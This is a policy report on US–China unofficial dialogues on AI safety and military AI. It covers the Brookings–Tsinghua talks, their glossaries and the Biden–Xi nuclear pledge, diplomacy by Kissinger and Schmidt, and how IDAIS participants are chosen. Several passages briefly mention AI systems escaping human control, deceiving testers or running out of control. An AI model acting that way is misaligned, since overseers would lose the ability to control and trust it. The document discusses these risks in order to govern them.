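Concordia writes English summaries of Chinese documents, such as a 90-page standards report, that few people in Washington or London have the language skills or time to read. The summaries often give the numbers of the relevant articles, so a Chinese speaker can check them against the original. Jeffrey Ding, an American scholar whose ChinAI newsletter also covers Chinese AI, recommended Concordia's first report, and The Economist has cited its database of papers.

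This makes Concordia a good source on the content of Chinese policies but a weaker one on the leadership's intentions, which even specialists struggle to determine. When media reported in 2026 that China might restrict foreign access to its open models, one contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether the motive was safety or a fear of leaking know-how.

What Concordia's newsletter leaves out is a bigger problem than its accuracy. Because its subject is AI safety in China, it reports safety work and omits most other things, so people who read nothing else will overestimate how much safety matters in Beijing. A newsletter that covered only American safety work would make Washington look similarly committed. A convener who also uses Concordia's contacts to find Chinese guests may not notice the problem, because those guests are likely to come from the same circle of experts whose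 views the newsletter reports.

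## What has the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security produced?

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS deals mainly with military AI, a subject that Concordia and the IDAIS scientists have mostly not addressed. In 14 rounds since October 2019, the two teams have produced two glossaries, a paper with authors from both countries, and an understanding that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024. Participants are proud of that endorsement, but no public evidence shows that the dialogue led to it.

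### How the talks began

In a 2025 Brookings webinar with members of both teams, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, described its origins. In about 2018, he said, people in Washington and Beijing were already talking about an AI arms race. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had recently shown how fast the technology was improving. Meserole worried that each country would see the other investing in military AI, assume the worst and speed up its own work. He also thought it made sense to begin with the two leading AI powers, because norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had started between the two superpowers and then reached other countries.

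Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, recalls that her center held a session on AI at a forum it hosted in July 2019, and that Brookings then asked Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, about holding a regular dialogue. Fu and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, led the early rounds. According to the South China Morning Post, the first three rounds covered which targets should be off limits to AI weapons and what data such weapons should use.

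The teams have met about twice a year, online during the pandemic and otherwise in third countries. Recent rounds took place in Bali, Dubai and Munich, where many of the participants already go for the annual security conference. The subject has gradually widened from weapons to include AI systems that escape human control. More than 40 people attended the 14th round in Munich in February 2026, where they discussed the meaning of "loss of control", ways to rank AI risks, and misuse of AI by non-state groups, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

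That change of subject exposed a disagreement about how capable AI will become. At the Brookings webinar, Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, said the Chinese team had been more skeptical about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, didn't believe current methods would lead to it. But his colleague Dong Ting said many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five years, and Xiao described a fierce debate inside China.

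### Fewer signatures, more colonels

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams change little between rounds. Unlike the IDAIS scientists, they don't sign a statement at the end of their meetings. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, was the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden. The Chinese team includes two retired senior colonels and a specialist in military law. It also has "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024).

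The talks are also closer to government than the scientists' meetings are. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) says that the two institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Both institutions call the dialogue Track II, but rounds that officials observe come close to Track 1.5.

The teams published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thinks this helped people speak freely, as did the dinners and side conversations at the early meetings. When the pandemic forced the talks online, the participants already knew each other.

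Meserole gives even more credit to early memos in which each team described how it understood AI systems to fail. An American general who believes that Chinese engineers don't understand these failures will expect China to field unsafe weapons quickly, and may cut corners to keep up. Meserole said the memos helped the teams answer people who made that argument. The memos are only a partial answer, because a memo from Tsinghua shows what some Chinese experts know but not how carefully the People's Liberation Army tests its weapons.

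The teams also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, said they began with short hypothetical cases, including one in which AI affected the use of nuclear weapons. She had wondered whether the group was ready for that subject and found that it was. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop an accident from turning into a war. Schneider wrote the scenarios so nobody could tell which country had made the mistake, much as the separate group that met in Thailand used invented countries.

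This is a good way to get experts talking about an accident without blaming each other. It is less useful for predicting what governments would do, because players on the same team have no reason to bluff or to suspect a trick. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found some of the most interesting information in their choices, because the differences showed which dangers worried each side most.

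In 2024, Tsinghua CISS planned to turn this work into a publication on how to design such scenarios. Its 2026 summary of the project lists research reports and three sets of AI terms, but no such publication.

### Two glossaries

The teams began work on a glossary because they kept using the same words to mean different things. The Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team proposed 42. Xiao and Zhu reported "consensus on 25 terms", and China Daily later described the result as a "shared glossary".

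The teams published two parallel glossaries in August 2024, each written by one side, and the definitions often differ, so neither description is quite right. Brookings explained that the aim was to compare the two countries' definitions rather than agree on the minimum both could accept. Any consensus on 25 terms seems to have been about which terms to define or how each side understood them.

The difference matters most for "autonomous weapons". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such a weapon counts as autonomous even if a human is watching and could stop it.

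The Chinese glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), instead follows a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022. It divides autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones, and would prohibit only the second kind. An unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics:

- It can kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
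- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that humans can't predict.

A drone that identifies and destroys an enemy radar without human approval is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, even if its operator could have called it back. Under the Chinese definition, it can't be "unacceptable", because someone could have stopped it. Few commanders would want a weapon that met all five Chinese conditions for "unacceptable", so China could support a ban on such weapons and give up almost nothing. Breaking Defense calls Beijing's usual definition of an autonomous weapon "uniquely narrow".

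The American definition covers more weapons, but the United States doesn't propose to ban them all. The Pentagon requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. Both countries have therefore left themselves plenty of room to develop autonomous weapons. In practice, the comparison is mainly useful to American negotiators, who will know to ask which weapons China means if it offers to ban autonomous ones.

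The two sides also disagree about "meaningful human control", a phrase that often comes up in debates about these weapons. The American glossary requires that operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a well-tested weapon. The Chinese glossary notes that the phrase "is not an official military term" and describes it as a human confirming the machine's choices at critical points, including just before a strike. As written, the Chinese definition is stricter about when a person must step in but places less emphasis on whether that person understands the situation. Neither definition is binding on either military, since the American glossary states that none of its definitions are official and the Chinese glossary offers only an "understanding" of the phrase.

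The teams later turned to more general risks. At the 12th round, in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American side defined an existential risk as one that would permanently harm at least a fifth of the world's population, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. Many AI safety researchers use the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so an American security expert and an IDAIS scientist could misunderstand each other.

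Much of the material in the glossaries was already public. The American team took many of its definitions from Pentagon documents, and the Chinese team drew on military reference works and national standards. A good analyst who read both languages could have compiled a similar list without attending the meetings. But the meetings let each team ask the other why it had chosen a definition. Dong, who joined the glossary group in 2023, said these conversations helped the teams find out where their views of the risks differed. The published glossaries contain little of that discussion, so they are less useful to people who weren't there.

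### A paper with authors from both sides

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* appears to be the only paper with authors from both teams. In it, Sisson sets out a way of thinking about military accidents involving AI, and Kahl, Xiao, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS, who also took part in the dialogue, respond.

Melanie Sisson, an American participant, divides a crisis into four phases. For example, a software fault in a naval drone (initiation) might make it ram a patrol ship (action), killing several sailors (effect), after which their government would have to decide whether to retaliate (response). The two countries could try to prevent such accidents, or prepare to limit the damage when one happens.

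They can't work on every possible accident at once, so Sisson considers three ways to choose. They could start with the largest risks, multiplying the probability of each accident by the harm it would do, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could instead count how many foreseeable scenarios involve each kind of system, although nobody will foresee every scenario. Or they could start with the technology closest to use, which requires predicting how fast engineers will develop it. Sisson sees no reason to think any of these methods is best. Sun would begin with technology that is nearly ready and keep watching the rest, in case something immature suddenly advances.

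Kahl sees verification as a harder problem. A missile treaty works partly because inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that runs AI software may look exactly like one that doesn't. The same software may also have civilian uses. To check an agreement, each country's inspectors would need to look deep inside the other's systems, and neither military would want to reveal its weaknesses or make spying easier.

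Kahl therefore recommends steps that would help even without full verification. For instance, the two militaries could warn each other before exercises with drone swarms and agree on how to confirm that an urgent message from the other side is real and not an AI forgery. In ordinary peacetime encounters, such as when fighter jets intercept a foreign plane, both could promise that a human would approve any use of weapons. These proposals are specific enough for officials to use, but they are his own and not a joint position.

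Sun doubts that a promise of human control means much by itself. He writes that in many systems that supposedly have a human in charge, that person only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. American critics of Chinese promises also make this point, and it is encouraging to see a Tsinghua scholar put it in print. However, he is writing about systems in general and doesn't name any Chinese ones.

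Xiao's response is more political. She argues that the two countries are caught in a "security dilemma", in which each side's efforts to protect itself frighten the other. From China's perspective, she writes, American export controls and sanctions on Chinese companies are an attempt to contain China and deny it a "legitimate right to technological progress". The passage helps American readers understand how Beijing sees the controls, but a hawk would notice that it also puts Beijing's case against them on a Washington think tank's website.

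### The Chinese team's report of June 2026

The Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of essays in June 2026, after Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. In it, five members of the Chinese team draw on the earlier rounds. No Americans contributed, so the collection shows what the Chinese team wanted the official dialogue to cover, rather than what the two teams had agreed on.

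The most useful essay is by Qi Haotian of Peking University, who thinks the two governments should use a hotline for AI accidents only to establish whether something dangerous is really happening, whether it is spreading, and whether someone has faked the evidence. They shouldn't try to settle who is to blame during the crisis. He suggests a short standard message with the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about the source, and what the sender is doing to contain the problem. This format would be easier to agree on than a general promise to communicate, but the hotline would still fail if one side didn't answer, as happened with the military phone line during the 2023 balloon crisis.

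Dong writes about disinformation, which she says has "barely entered the conversation" between the two countries, though Schneider had listed it among the subjects of the team's scenarios. A fake video of a clash at sea could cause public anger within hours, while experts might need days to show that it was fake. Dong proposes that the governments consult for a few hours before responding politically. She compares this to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which sometimes gave leaders more time to think, though it didn't settle the two sides' disputes.

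Qi also claims that Track II dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but he doesn't give an example. The only plausible one that other participants mention is the nuclear pledge.

### Did the dialogue lead to the nuclear pledge?

Brookings published the dialogue's position on nuclear weapons in April 2024. According to the American organizers, both teams believed that humans, not AI systems, must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle seven months later at a meeting in Lima.

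At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Kahl said that the two teams had agreed on the principle and that they were proud the presidents had endorsed it, but he didn't say that the teams' agreement had led to the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further, attributing progress on human control of nuclear weapons to the publication of a common glossary.

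Forrest's version is hard to believe. The glossaries came out less than three months before the Lima meeting, and the August 2024 versions have no entry on nuclear command. The pledge that a human will decide whether to launch a missile also doesn't depend on any of the technical distinctions that the glossaries explain, such as what counts as an unmanned surface vessel.

More plausibly, the dialogue helped each government learn what the other might accept. It could do this because the organizers sent reports to officials, and Tsinghua CISS also does research for China's foreign ministry. If Chinese experts with those contacts kept agreeing that humans must control nuclear weapons, American officials could reasonably conclude that Beijing would not reject the idea. Chinese officials could have learned the same about Washington.

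But Washington didn't need the dialogue to adopt the principle. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly called on China and Russia to make a commitment similar to that of the United States, Britain and France. Beijing therefore knew what Washington wanted regardless of what Chinese scholars heard in Munich.

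It is unclear whether the dialogue helped persuade Beijing. China had long said that military AI should stay under human control, so the pledge changed its position little. Xi also gave up very little by making it, because the leader of a party that insists on absolute control of its army is very unlikely to want to hand that decision to a computer.

The Chinese team's publications don't settle the matter. In the same month as the Brookings article, Tsinghua CISS published a list of the dialogue's results that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Xiao and Zhu also left them out later that month, noting only that both sides stressed the role of humans in managing a crisis. The Chinese experts may have considered the subject too sensitive to discuss in public before Xi had spoken, or they may have thought the understanding less important than the Americans did. After the Lima meeting, Xiao, Sun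 and Qi all wrote openly about the pledge.

Other unofficial talks could also have contributed. Jack Shanahan, who credits Track II work for the pledge, told DefenseScoop before the Thailand meeting that he wanted unofficial discussions of AI and nuclear command to inform official ones. The effects of the two series would be very hard to separate from each other or from those of direct diplomacy.

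Testimony from officials would be better evidence. A Chinese official might say that a Tsinghua report changed the ministry's advice to Xi, or an American negotiator might say that the dialogue showed him which wording to propose. Beran gave that kind of account for the resumption of military contacts, but no official is known to have given one for the nuclear pledge.

The pledge also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the AI that might inform that decision. If an early-warning system showed missiles landing in ten minutes, a president would formally be in control but would have little time to find out whether the system was wrong. Qi writes that AI is entering nuclear systems at many points, so human control of the launch decision addresses only part of the problem. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in these systems unrealistic and wants experts to work out which uses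 are too dangerous. Kahl wants both countries to promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Neither these proposals nor the original pledge would be easy to verify.

### Why the dialogue has lasted

R. David Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust, which fits what he says about the two governments. But Meserole and Xiao both say the participants came to trust each other. The two accounts are compatible, because an American professor can trust a Chinese colleague to explain his views honestly without trusting the army that colleague once served in. The danger is that trusting their colleagues makes participants too optimistic about whether the army can be trusted.

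Xiao says both teams also thought that the subject was too important to drop and that experts should start preparing before governments were ready to talk. They were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five main nuclear powers, including the United States and China, published in 2022 after what she called ten years of difficult discussions.

Xiao believed that the dialogue had met its original goal of building understanding among the experts, but said that political tension had limited its progress and new sanctions had made it harder to hold meetings. The teams had also explored confidence-building measures, such as advance warnings that make military activity less alarming. Xiao said that distrust and technological competition had made the prospects for these measures more uncertain. Hass told Brookings in July 2026 that progress had been "very jagged", with some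 meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and others that moved the discussion forward a good deal.

American participants also complain that China is not open enough about its military AI policies. Schneider said at the Brookings webinar that the United States had published its policies, but the Americans were still waiting for comparable public documents from China. Qi's 2026 essay cites several Chinese policy papers, but these mostly state general principles. The Pentagon's directive sets out what its officials must do before they build or field certain weapons.

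A journalist asked the panel how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, which is close to the question the dialogue was set up to answer. Three of the dialogue's Chinese members were on the call. Schneider pointed out that nobody there could speak for either military, then answered for the American side. None of the Chinese participants answered, and Hass moved on to the next question.

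## What part have Kissinger, Schmidt and other establishment figures played?

A few prominent Americans have had the personal standing to raise AI with Chinese leaders. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state who arranged President Nixon's opening to China, did so in Beijing in July 2023, four months before he died at 100. Three associates have kept making his case: Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft; and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. Kissinger had better access in Beijing than any of the IDAIS scientists. Little is publicly known about what these men have said in private, and nobody has traced an agreement on AI to them.

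### Kissinger's last trip to Beijing

Kissinger at first doubted that arms control could work for AI. In a 2019 talk at MIT, he said rivals would share much less about AI than they had about nuclear weapons because "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). By November 2022 he was calling AI the new frontier of arms control. The columnist Ignatius quotes him in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* as saying that, without limits, AI was "simply a mad race for some catastrophe".

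Xi Jinping received Kissinger on 20 July 2023. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023) reports that Xi praised the "right choice" that Kissinger, Nixon and China's leaders had made 52 years earlier. A CNN report on KTVZ noted that Secretary of State Antony Blinken was the only serving American official to see Xi that summer, and that John Kerry, the climate envoy, did not meet him. Townhall (2023), a conservative website, pointed out that China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, had refused direct talks with his American counterpart but met Kissinger.

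The only evidence that AI came up on Kissinger's trip is one line in Newser's *Kissinger Gets a Warm Welcome From Xi Jinping*, a digest of other outlets' reports. The digest cites officials as saying he discussed subjects including AI and the war in Ukraine, but it doesn't say what he proposed or how his hosts replied. American officials stressed that he had come as a private citizen.

It is also unclear whether Kissinger started a lasting dialogue. The Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025) says that at 100 he was trying to get the United States and China to begin AI arms limitation talks. He and Allison wrote that they had explored the dangers for two years with "a group of technology leaders", and mentioned discussions with "key scientists in both governments". They named nobody from either country. Kissinger may have been organizing a Track II series with regular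 members, or he may just have been consulting people he knew.

### The analogy with nuclear weapons

Kissinger and Allison set out the thinking behind the effort in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Foreign Affairs, October 2023). They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union found "islands of shared interests" while each was trying to get ahead of the other. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, so they brought about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They also secured their own arsenals against theft by terrorists and told each other something about how they did so. Above all, both came to see that a nuclear war would destroy them.

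Kissinger and Allison argued that the United States and China are the only two countries able to train the most advanced models, which gives them a "narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines before others catch up.

Kissinger and Allison use the same history to reject bolder plans. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own all atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. They expect Elon Musk's proposed six-month pause in AI development and the psychologist Gary Marcus's proposed global body to control AI to fail too. They write that no great power has ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival.

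They also admit the analogy has limits. Governments built the bomb, while private companies are building AI and will give too little weight to the national interest. AI is also "conceptual" and hard to observe, a problem Kahl also raised about military drones. Arms control took decades, but limits on AI would have to come before armed forces depend on it, perhaps within about five years.

Verification is the hardest of these problems, and they don't solve it. They eventually want an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but IAEA inspectors rely largely on tracking nuclear material. Chip-based checks like those the scientists discussed in Venice might help, but they wouldn't show what a finished model can do or who has a copy.

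The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation no longer fits well, because the superpowers mostly didn't share their warheads, while Chinese developers now release capable models for anyone to download. Schmidt predicted in October 2026 that most countries would use Chinese models. China gains customers and influence this way, so it has little reason to sign a general pact against spreading AI. It might still agree to limit the spread of a few capabilities, such as help with designing pathogens.

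The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply to the essay, raises the political objection that Washington would be asking Beijing to help keep dangerous AI from everyone else while using export controls to keep advanced chips from China. A similar tension did not stop Washington and Moscow from signing arms treaties while Western countries were embargoing exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. But by then the Soviet Union could build all the missiles it wanted without Western help. Chinese laboratories, by contrast, say they are short of computing power, so the chip controls affect the technology under negotiation.

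Even successful arms control may not last. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, published by the Finnish research institute FIIA, finds some useful lessons in Cold War treaties but notes that several have since collapsed. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in 2023.

### What the two governments did

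As immediate steps, Kissinger and Allison wanted Biden and Xi to discuss AI privately around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November, and then create an advisory group, modelled on Track II, of American and Chinese AI scientists and other experts.

The first happened within weeks, when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and authorized the talks that opened in Geneva in 2024. The White House was already planning the meeting when the essay came out, so the essay didn't prompt it. The essay or Kissinger's visit may have helped put AI on the agenda, though no official has said so publicly. There is no public sign that the leaders set up the advisory group.

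The Geneva talks went much as the essay's critics would have expected. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported, citing four people who attended, that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Kissinger's standing had earned him a warm welcome in Beijing but had not removed that suspicion.

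### Allison, Mundie and Friedman

Allison has kept his access to senior Chinese officials. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, received him in Beijing in March 2024. *Китайският външен министър Уан И се срещна професора от Харвардския университет*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa based on Chinese radio, reports Allison as saying that the United States and China must cooperate and find the right way to get along. It doesn't mention AI. That autumn, in *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) advised American readers to "consult history" and recommended his essay with Kissinger as a starting point.

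Mundie finished *Genesis*, a book about AI, with Kissinger and Schmidt. Public accounts of his meetings with Chinese counterparts are hard to find, perhaps only because he keeps them private. His most visible influence is on Thomas Friedman, the New York Times columnist. Currier (2024) quotes a column in which Friedman says he has benefited from "tutorials" with Mundie.

In May 2026 Friedman used Mundie's version of the nuclear argument in The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*. He quoted Mundie as saying the United States and China had "recreated mutually assured destruction" in cyberspace, because each could cut the power to the other's capital. AI agents could now give small groups that ability. A criminal gang has no power grid for either country to threaten in return, so deterrence wouldn't work, and both governments would have a reason to stop it.

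flyingpenguin's *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie* criticizes Friedman for taking all this from one man and lacking the knowledge to question him. The criticism is partly fair, but in London that April the IDAIS scientists gave much the same warning about cyberattacks, so Mundie isn't the only source for the danger. The claim that this danger will push Washington and Beijing into deep cooperation is much more speculative.

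On 23 October 2026, Wang Yi met Friedman and John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board, at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Brookings' China center is named after Thornton. UDN's *大陸外長王毅：中美有責任共同發展、管控AI* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which the two Americans call malicious use of AI the greatest risk to stability between the countries. Wang replied that the two sides should guard against risks but also cooperate, and should work out global rules and standards. The governments had already agreed in September to hold an AI dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *王毅：中美有能力发展和管控人工智能* (2026), so the Xiong'an meeting can't have led to either.

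### Schmidt's double position

Schmidt has done more than the others to shape American competition with China. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which delivered its final report in March 2021. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep China from getting the most advanced chipmaking machines. Kissinger and Allison credit the commission with giving "impetus and direction" to American military and intelligence work on AI.

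The same report recommended seeking a commitment from China and Russia that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed that principle more than three years later. Schmidt was therefore open to agreements with China even when he was more hawkish.

In an essay for the journal Daedalus, Schmidt (2022) wrote that even while competing, "rivals should explore limits on AI capabilities". In May 2023 he warned that the United States was only "slightly ahead" of China (Fortune, 2023). In March 2025 he, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executive Alexandr Wang published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They advised Washington against a crash program to build superhuman AI, because China might sabotage it, but also wanted the United States to make more of its own chips.

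That July, Schmidt argued for cooperation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In a public conversation with Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive who is now a senior figure in Hong Kong academia, he said that both countries had an interest in keeping AI under human control. Shum is the clearest example of a named Chinese counterpart, though their conversation was a conference event rather than a diplomatic meeting. Schmidt may well have held private meetings in China too, but no results from any such meeting have become public.

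By October 2026 Schmidt sounded friendlier still. He told a business conference in San Francisco that China was not America's enemy and that their competition was not zero-sum, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He put the American lead in AI at about six months, compared with one to two years not long before. The item is a single paragraph in a Chinese state newspaper, which would have had little reason to include anything he said about beating China.

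His policy has changed less than his tone. Since at least 2022 he has wanted both competition and some agreed limits, though he has drawn different lessons from a narrow American lead. In 2021 he cited it as a reason to spend more and restrict exports, and in 2026 he mentioned it alongside a call for talks. Both responses can make sense, since a country that can't count on staying ahead has more to gain from agreed limits. But a hawk would say that Washington shouldn't use a six-month lead as a bargaining chip.

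### How this channel compares with the scientists' meetings

Kissinger could talk to Xi directly. The highest-ranking Chinese leader known to have met an IDAIS scientist around the time of an IDAIS meeting is Chen Jining, the Shanghai Party secretary, who met Geoffrey Hinton. A president may take AI more seriously if he hears about it from someone he respects, and a consensus statement might not reach him.

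Kissinger couldn't explain how to test a model for deception. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* mocks an event he did with Schmidt and introduces him as a "former Theranos board member", a reference to the company whose blood tests didn't work. His access was also personal and ended with his death, whereas the Safe AI Forum could invite another scientist if Bengio left IDAIS.

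The larger difference is that IDAIS participants, who also argue in private, sign a text that outsiders can check and criticize. Kissinger left no public record of his proposals in Beijing. The fullest account of such a meeting often comes from the Chinese government, which chooses what to report. According to the Chinese account of the Xiong'an meeting, Thornton and Friedman endorsed "constructive strategic stability", much as Chinese reports said the Asia Society's delegates did in August. There is no agreed text from Xiong'an to compare with that account.

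These men also had business interests that voters and officials couldn't easily examine. Kissinger ran a consulting firm that kept its client list secret, and in 2002 he resigned as chairman of the September 11 commission rather than disclose the list. Mundie was still advising Microsoft in 2024, by Friedman's account. Besides funding grants through his foundations, Schmidt has invested in AI companies and founded a maker of military drones. Not all of these interests favour Beijing, since a drone company gains from rivalry. Some of the scientists' dialogue partners have business interests too, as the chief executive of Zhipu AI signed the Beijing red lines.

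### How hawks have received it

Most published hawkish criticism is about Kissinger's visit as a whole, and little of it deals with AI. In a post that Townhall reprinted, Gordon Chang, a well-known American critic of Beijing, wrote that Xi, judging by his words, seemed to think Kissinger had "advanced #China's interests over ours". The Washington Times (2023) opened its report with the message Kissinger received in Beijing that any Western effort to transform or encircle China was "impossible".

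Hawks had some reason for suspicion. Newser's digest describes China as re-engaging "on its own terms, with Americans that it regards as trustworthy". The South China Morning Post reported that Xi urged Kissinger to help bring relations back on track when Beijing wanted Washington to lift its technology restrictions. Even a Chinese scholar, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, thought the visit showed Beijing's "anxiety about how to influence and persuade" Americans, according to The San Juan Daily Star's *Frustrated by Biden, China Courts Old Friends Like Kissinger*. By meeting Kissinger while refusing to see the Pentagon's chief, China's defence minister could look open to dialogue without having to discuss anything with the people who command American forces.

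Schmidt ought to be harder for hawks to dismiss, since they share much of his commission's agenda. Few hawks have responded publicly to his calls for talks, so it is hard to say whether this common ground has helped him. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on governing AI, which suggests that Schmidt hadn't persuaded many of them by then.

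Friedman's case is some evidence against the fear that Beijing's guests come home repeating its views. After touring Chinese factories in late 2026, he wrote that the United States should "rebuild its leverage" over China. *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, agrees with him that hackers and out-of-control models are common enemies, but calls his advice a zero-sum formula and asks whether Washington is willing to treat China as an equal.

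## How are the Chinese and Western participants chosen?

IDAIS mostly brings together people who already worry about extreme risks from AI, and it seems to find many of them through its founders and the institutions that host its meetings. Because participants share this concern and hardly any are China hawks, agreement is easier to reach but also less surprising.

### The organizers' handbook

The best evidence of what the organizers look for is the October 2023 handbook by Guest and colleagues, since Fynn Heide co-wrote it. It is general advice, not a record of whom IDAIS invited, and Guest and colleagues admit they had little experience of AI safety dialogues in particular.

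They recommend choosing people who will engage constructively, meaning those who see how hard the problem is, want to solve it, will follow the meeting's rules and are ready to look beyond official positions. Participants should also have good contacts in the groups the dialogue is meant to influence. But criteria meant to keep out troublemakers can also keep out sceptics, because people who think AI will never threaten humanity see no problem to solve.

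In the dialogues Guest and colleagues have in mind, most participants have a technical background in AI. Technical questions are more likely than political ones to have a right answer that people can look for together, and the habit of working together might carry over into politics. But engineers could also teach each other how to build more powerful systems, so Guest and colleagues suggest a rule against sharing technical specifics, and inviting people who are likely to obey it. They also warn that talk of catastrophe can backfire, because they and people they knew had repeatedly seen listeners respond by wanting their own side to develop AI faster.

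The paper generally recommends inviting people from other countries as well. This makes a meeting look less like a contest between the United States and China, and may make it less controversial for Americans to attend. But neutral guests are hard to find. Besides the United States and China, the ten countries that produced the most AI research were all clear American allies except India. A Chinese participant could feel outnumbered if the other guests were Canadian and British, but guests from neutral countries or China's allies might know less about AI. Agreement also becomes harder as more countries take part.

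The authors see no single right answer on how much turnover there should be among participants. New people bring new contacts and expertise, while returning ones know the rules and trust each other more. Choosing people who speak fluent English avoids the delays of interpretation but excludes some good researchers, mostly Chinese ones.

Guest and colleagues advise organizers to invite people with diverse views of the other country, so that a group isn't made up only of hawks or only of doves. One reason they give is that a hawkish audience might otherwise ignore the results. In their section on selecting participants, they don't recommend a similar range of views on whether AI poses an extreme risk.

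### Who signs

The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* name the participants in the first four meetings who were willing to be identified. The table counts people by where they work, not by nationality. It counts Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, among those from Chinese institutions, although the lists give no post for her.

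| Meeting | Signatories | From Chinese institutions | Had signed an earlier statement | Work at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | None possible | 0 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 16 | 2 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 21 | 3 |

Another version of the IDAIS list adds Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, to the Venice signatories. That would make the Venice figures 33, 12 and 18, and the number from companies would still be two. According to Tsinghua IIIS, all four founders also signed in London in 2026.

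Of the 58 people who signed at least one of the four statements, 25 were from Chinese institutions. Their share depended heavily on where the meeting was held. They were about a fifth of the signatories at Ditchley and more than half in Beijing. Only three of the 24 signatories in Beijing worked at American institutions, not counting Heide and Adam Gleave, whose organizations were running the event. Three others were based in Canada: Hinton, Bengio and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, who was then in Toronto. The Western side was at least as much Canadian and British as American, though people often describe the meeting as American scientists talking to Chinese ones.

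Six people gave 19 of the 43 Chinese signatures: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Fu Ying and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI. Even so, the Chinese side has changed more than the Western one. In Shanghai, eight of the 15 signatories from Chinese institutions were new, compared with three of the other 17. The local hosts probably explain much of this.

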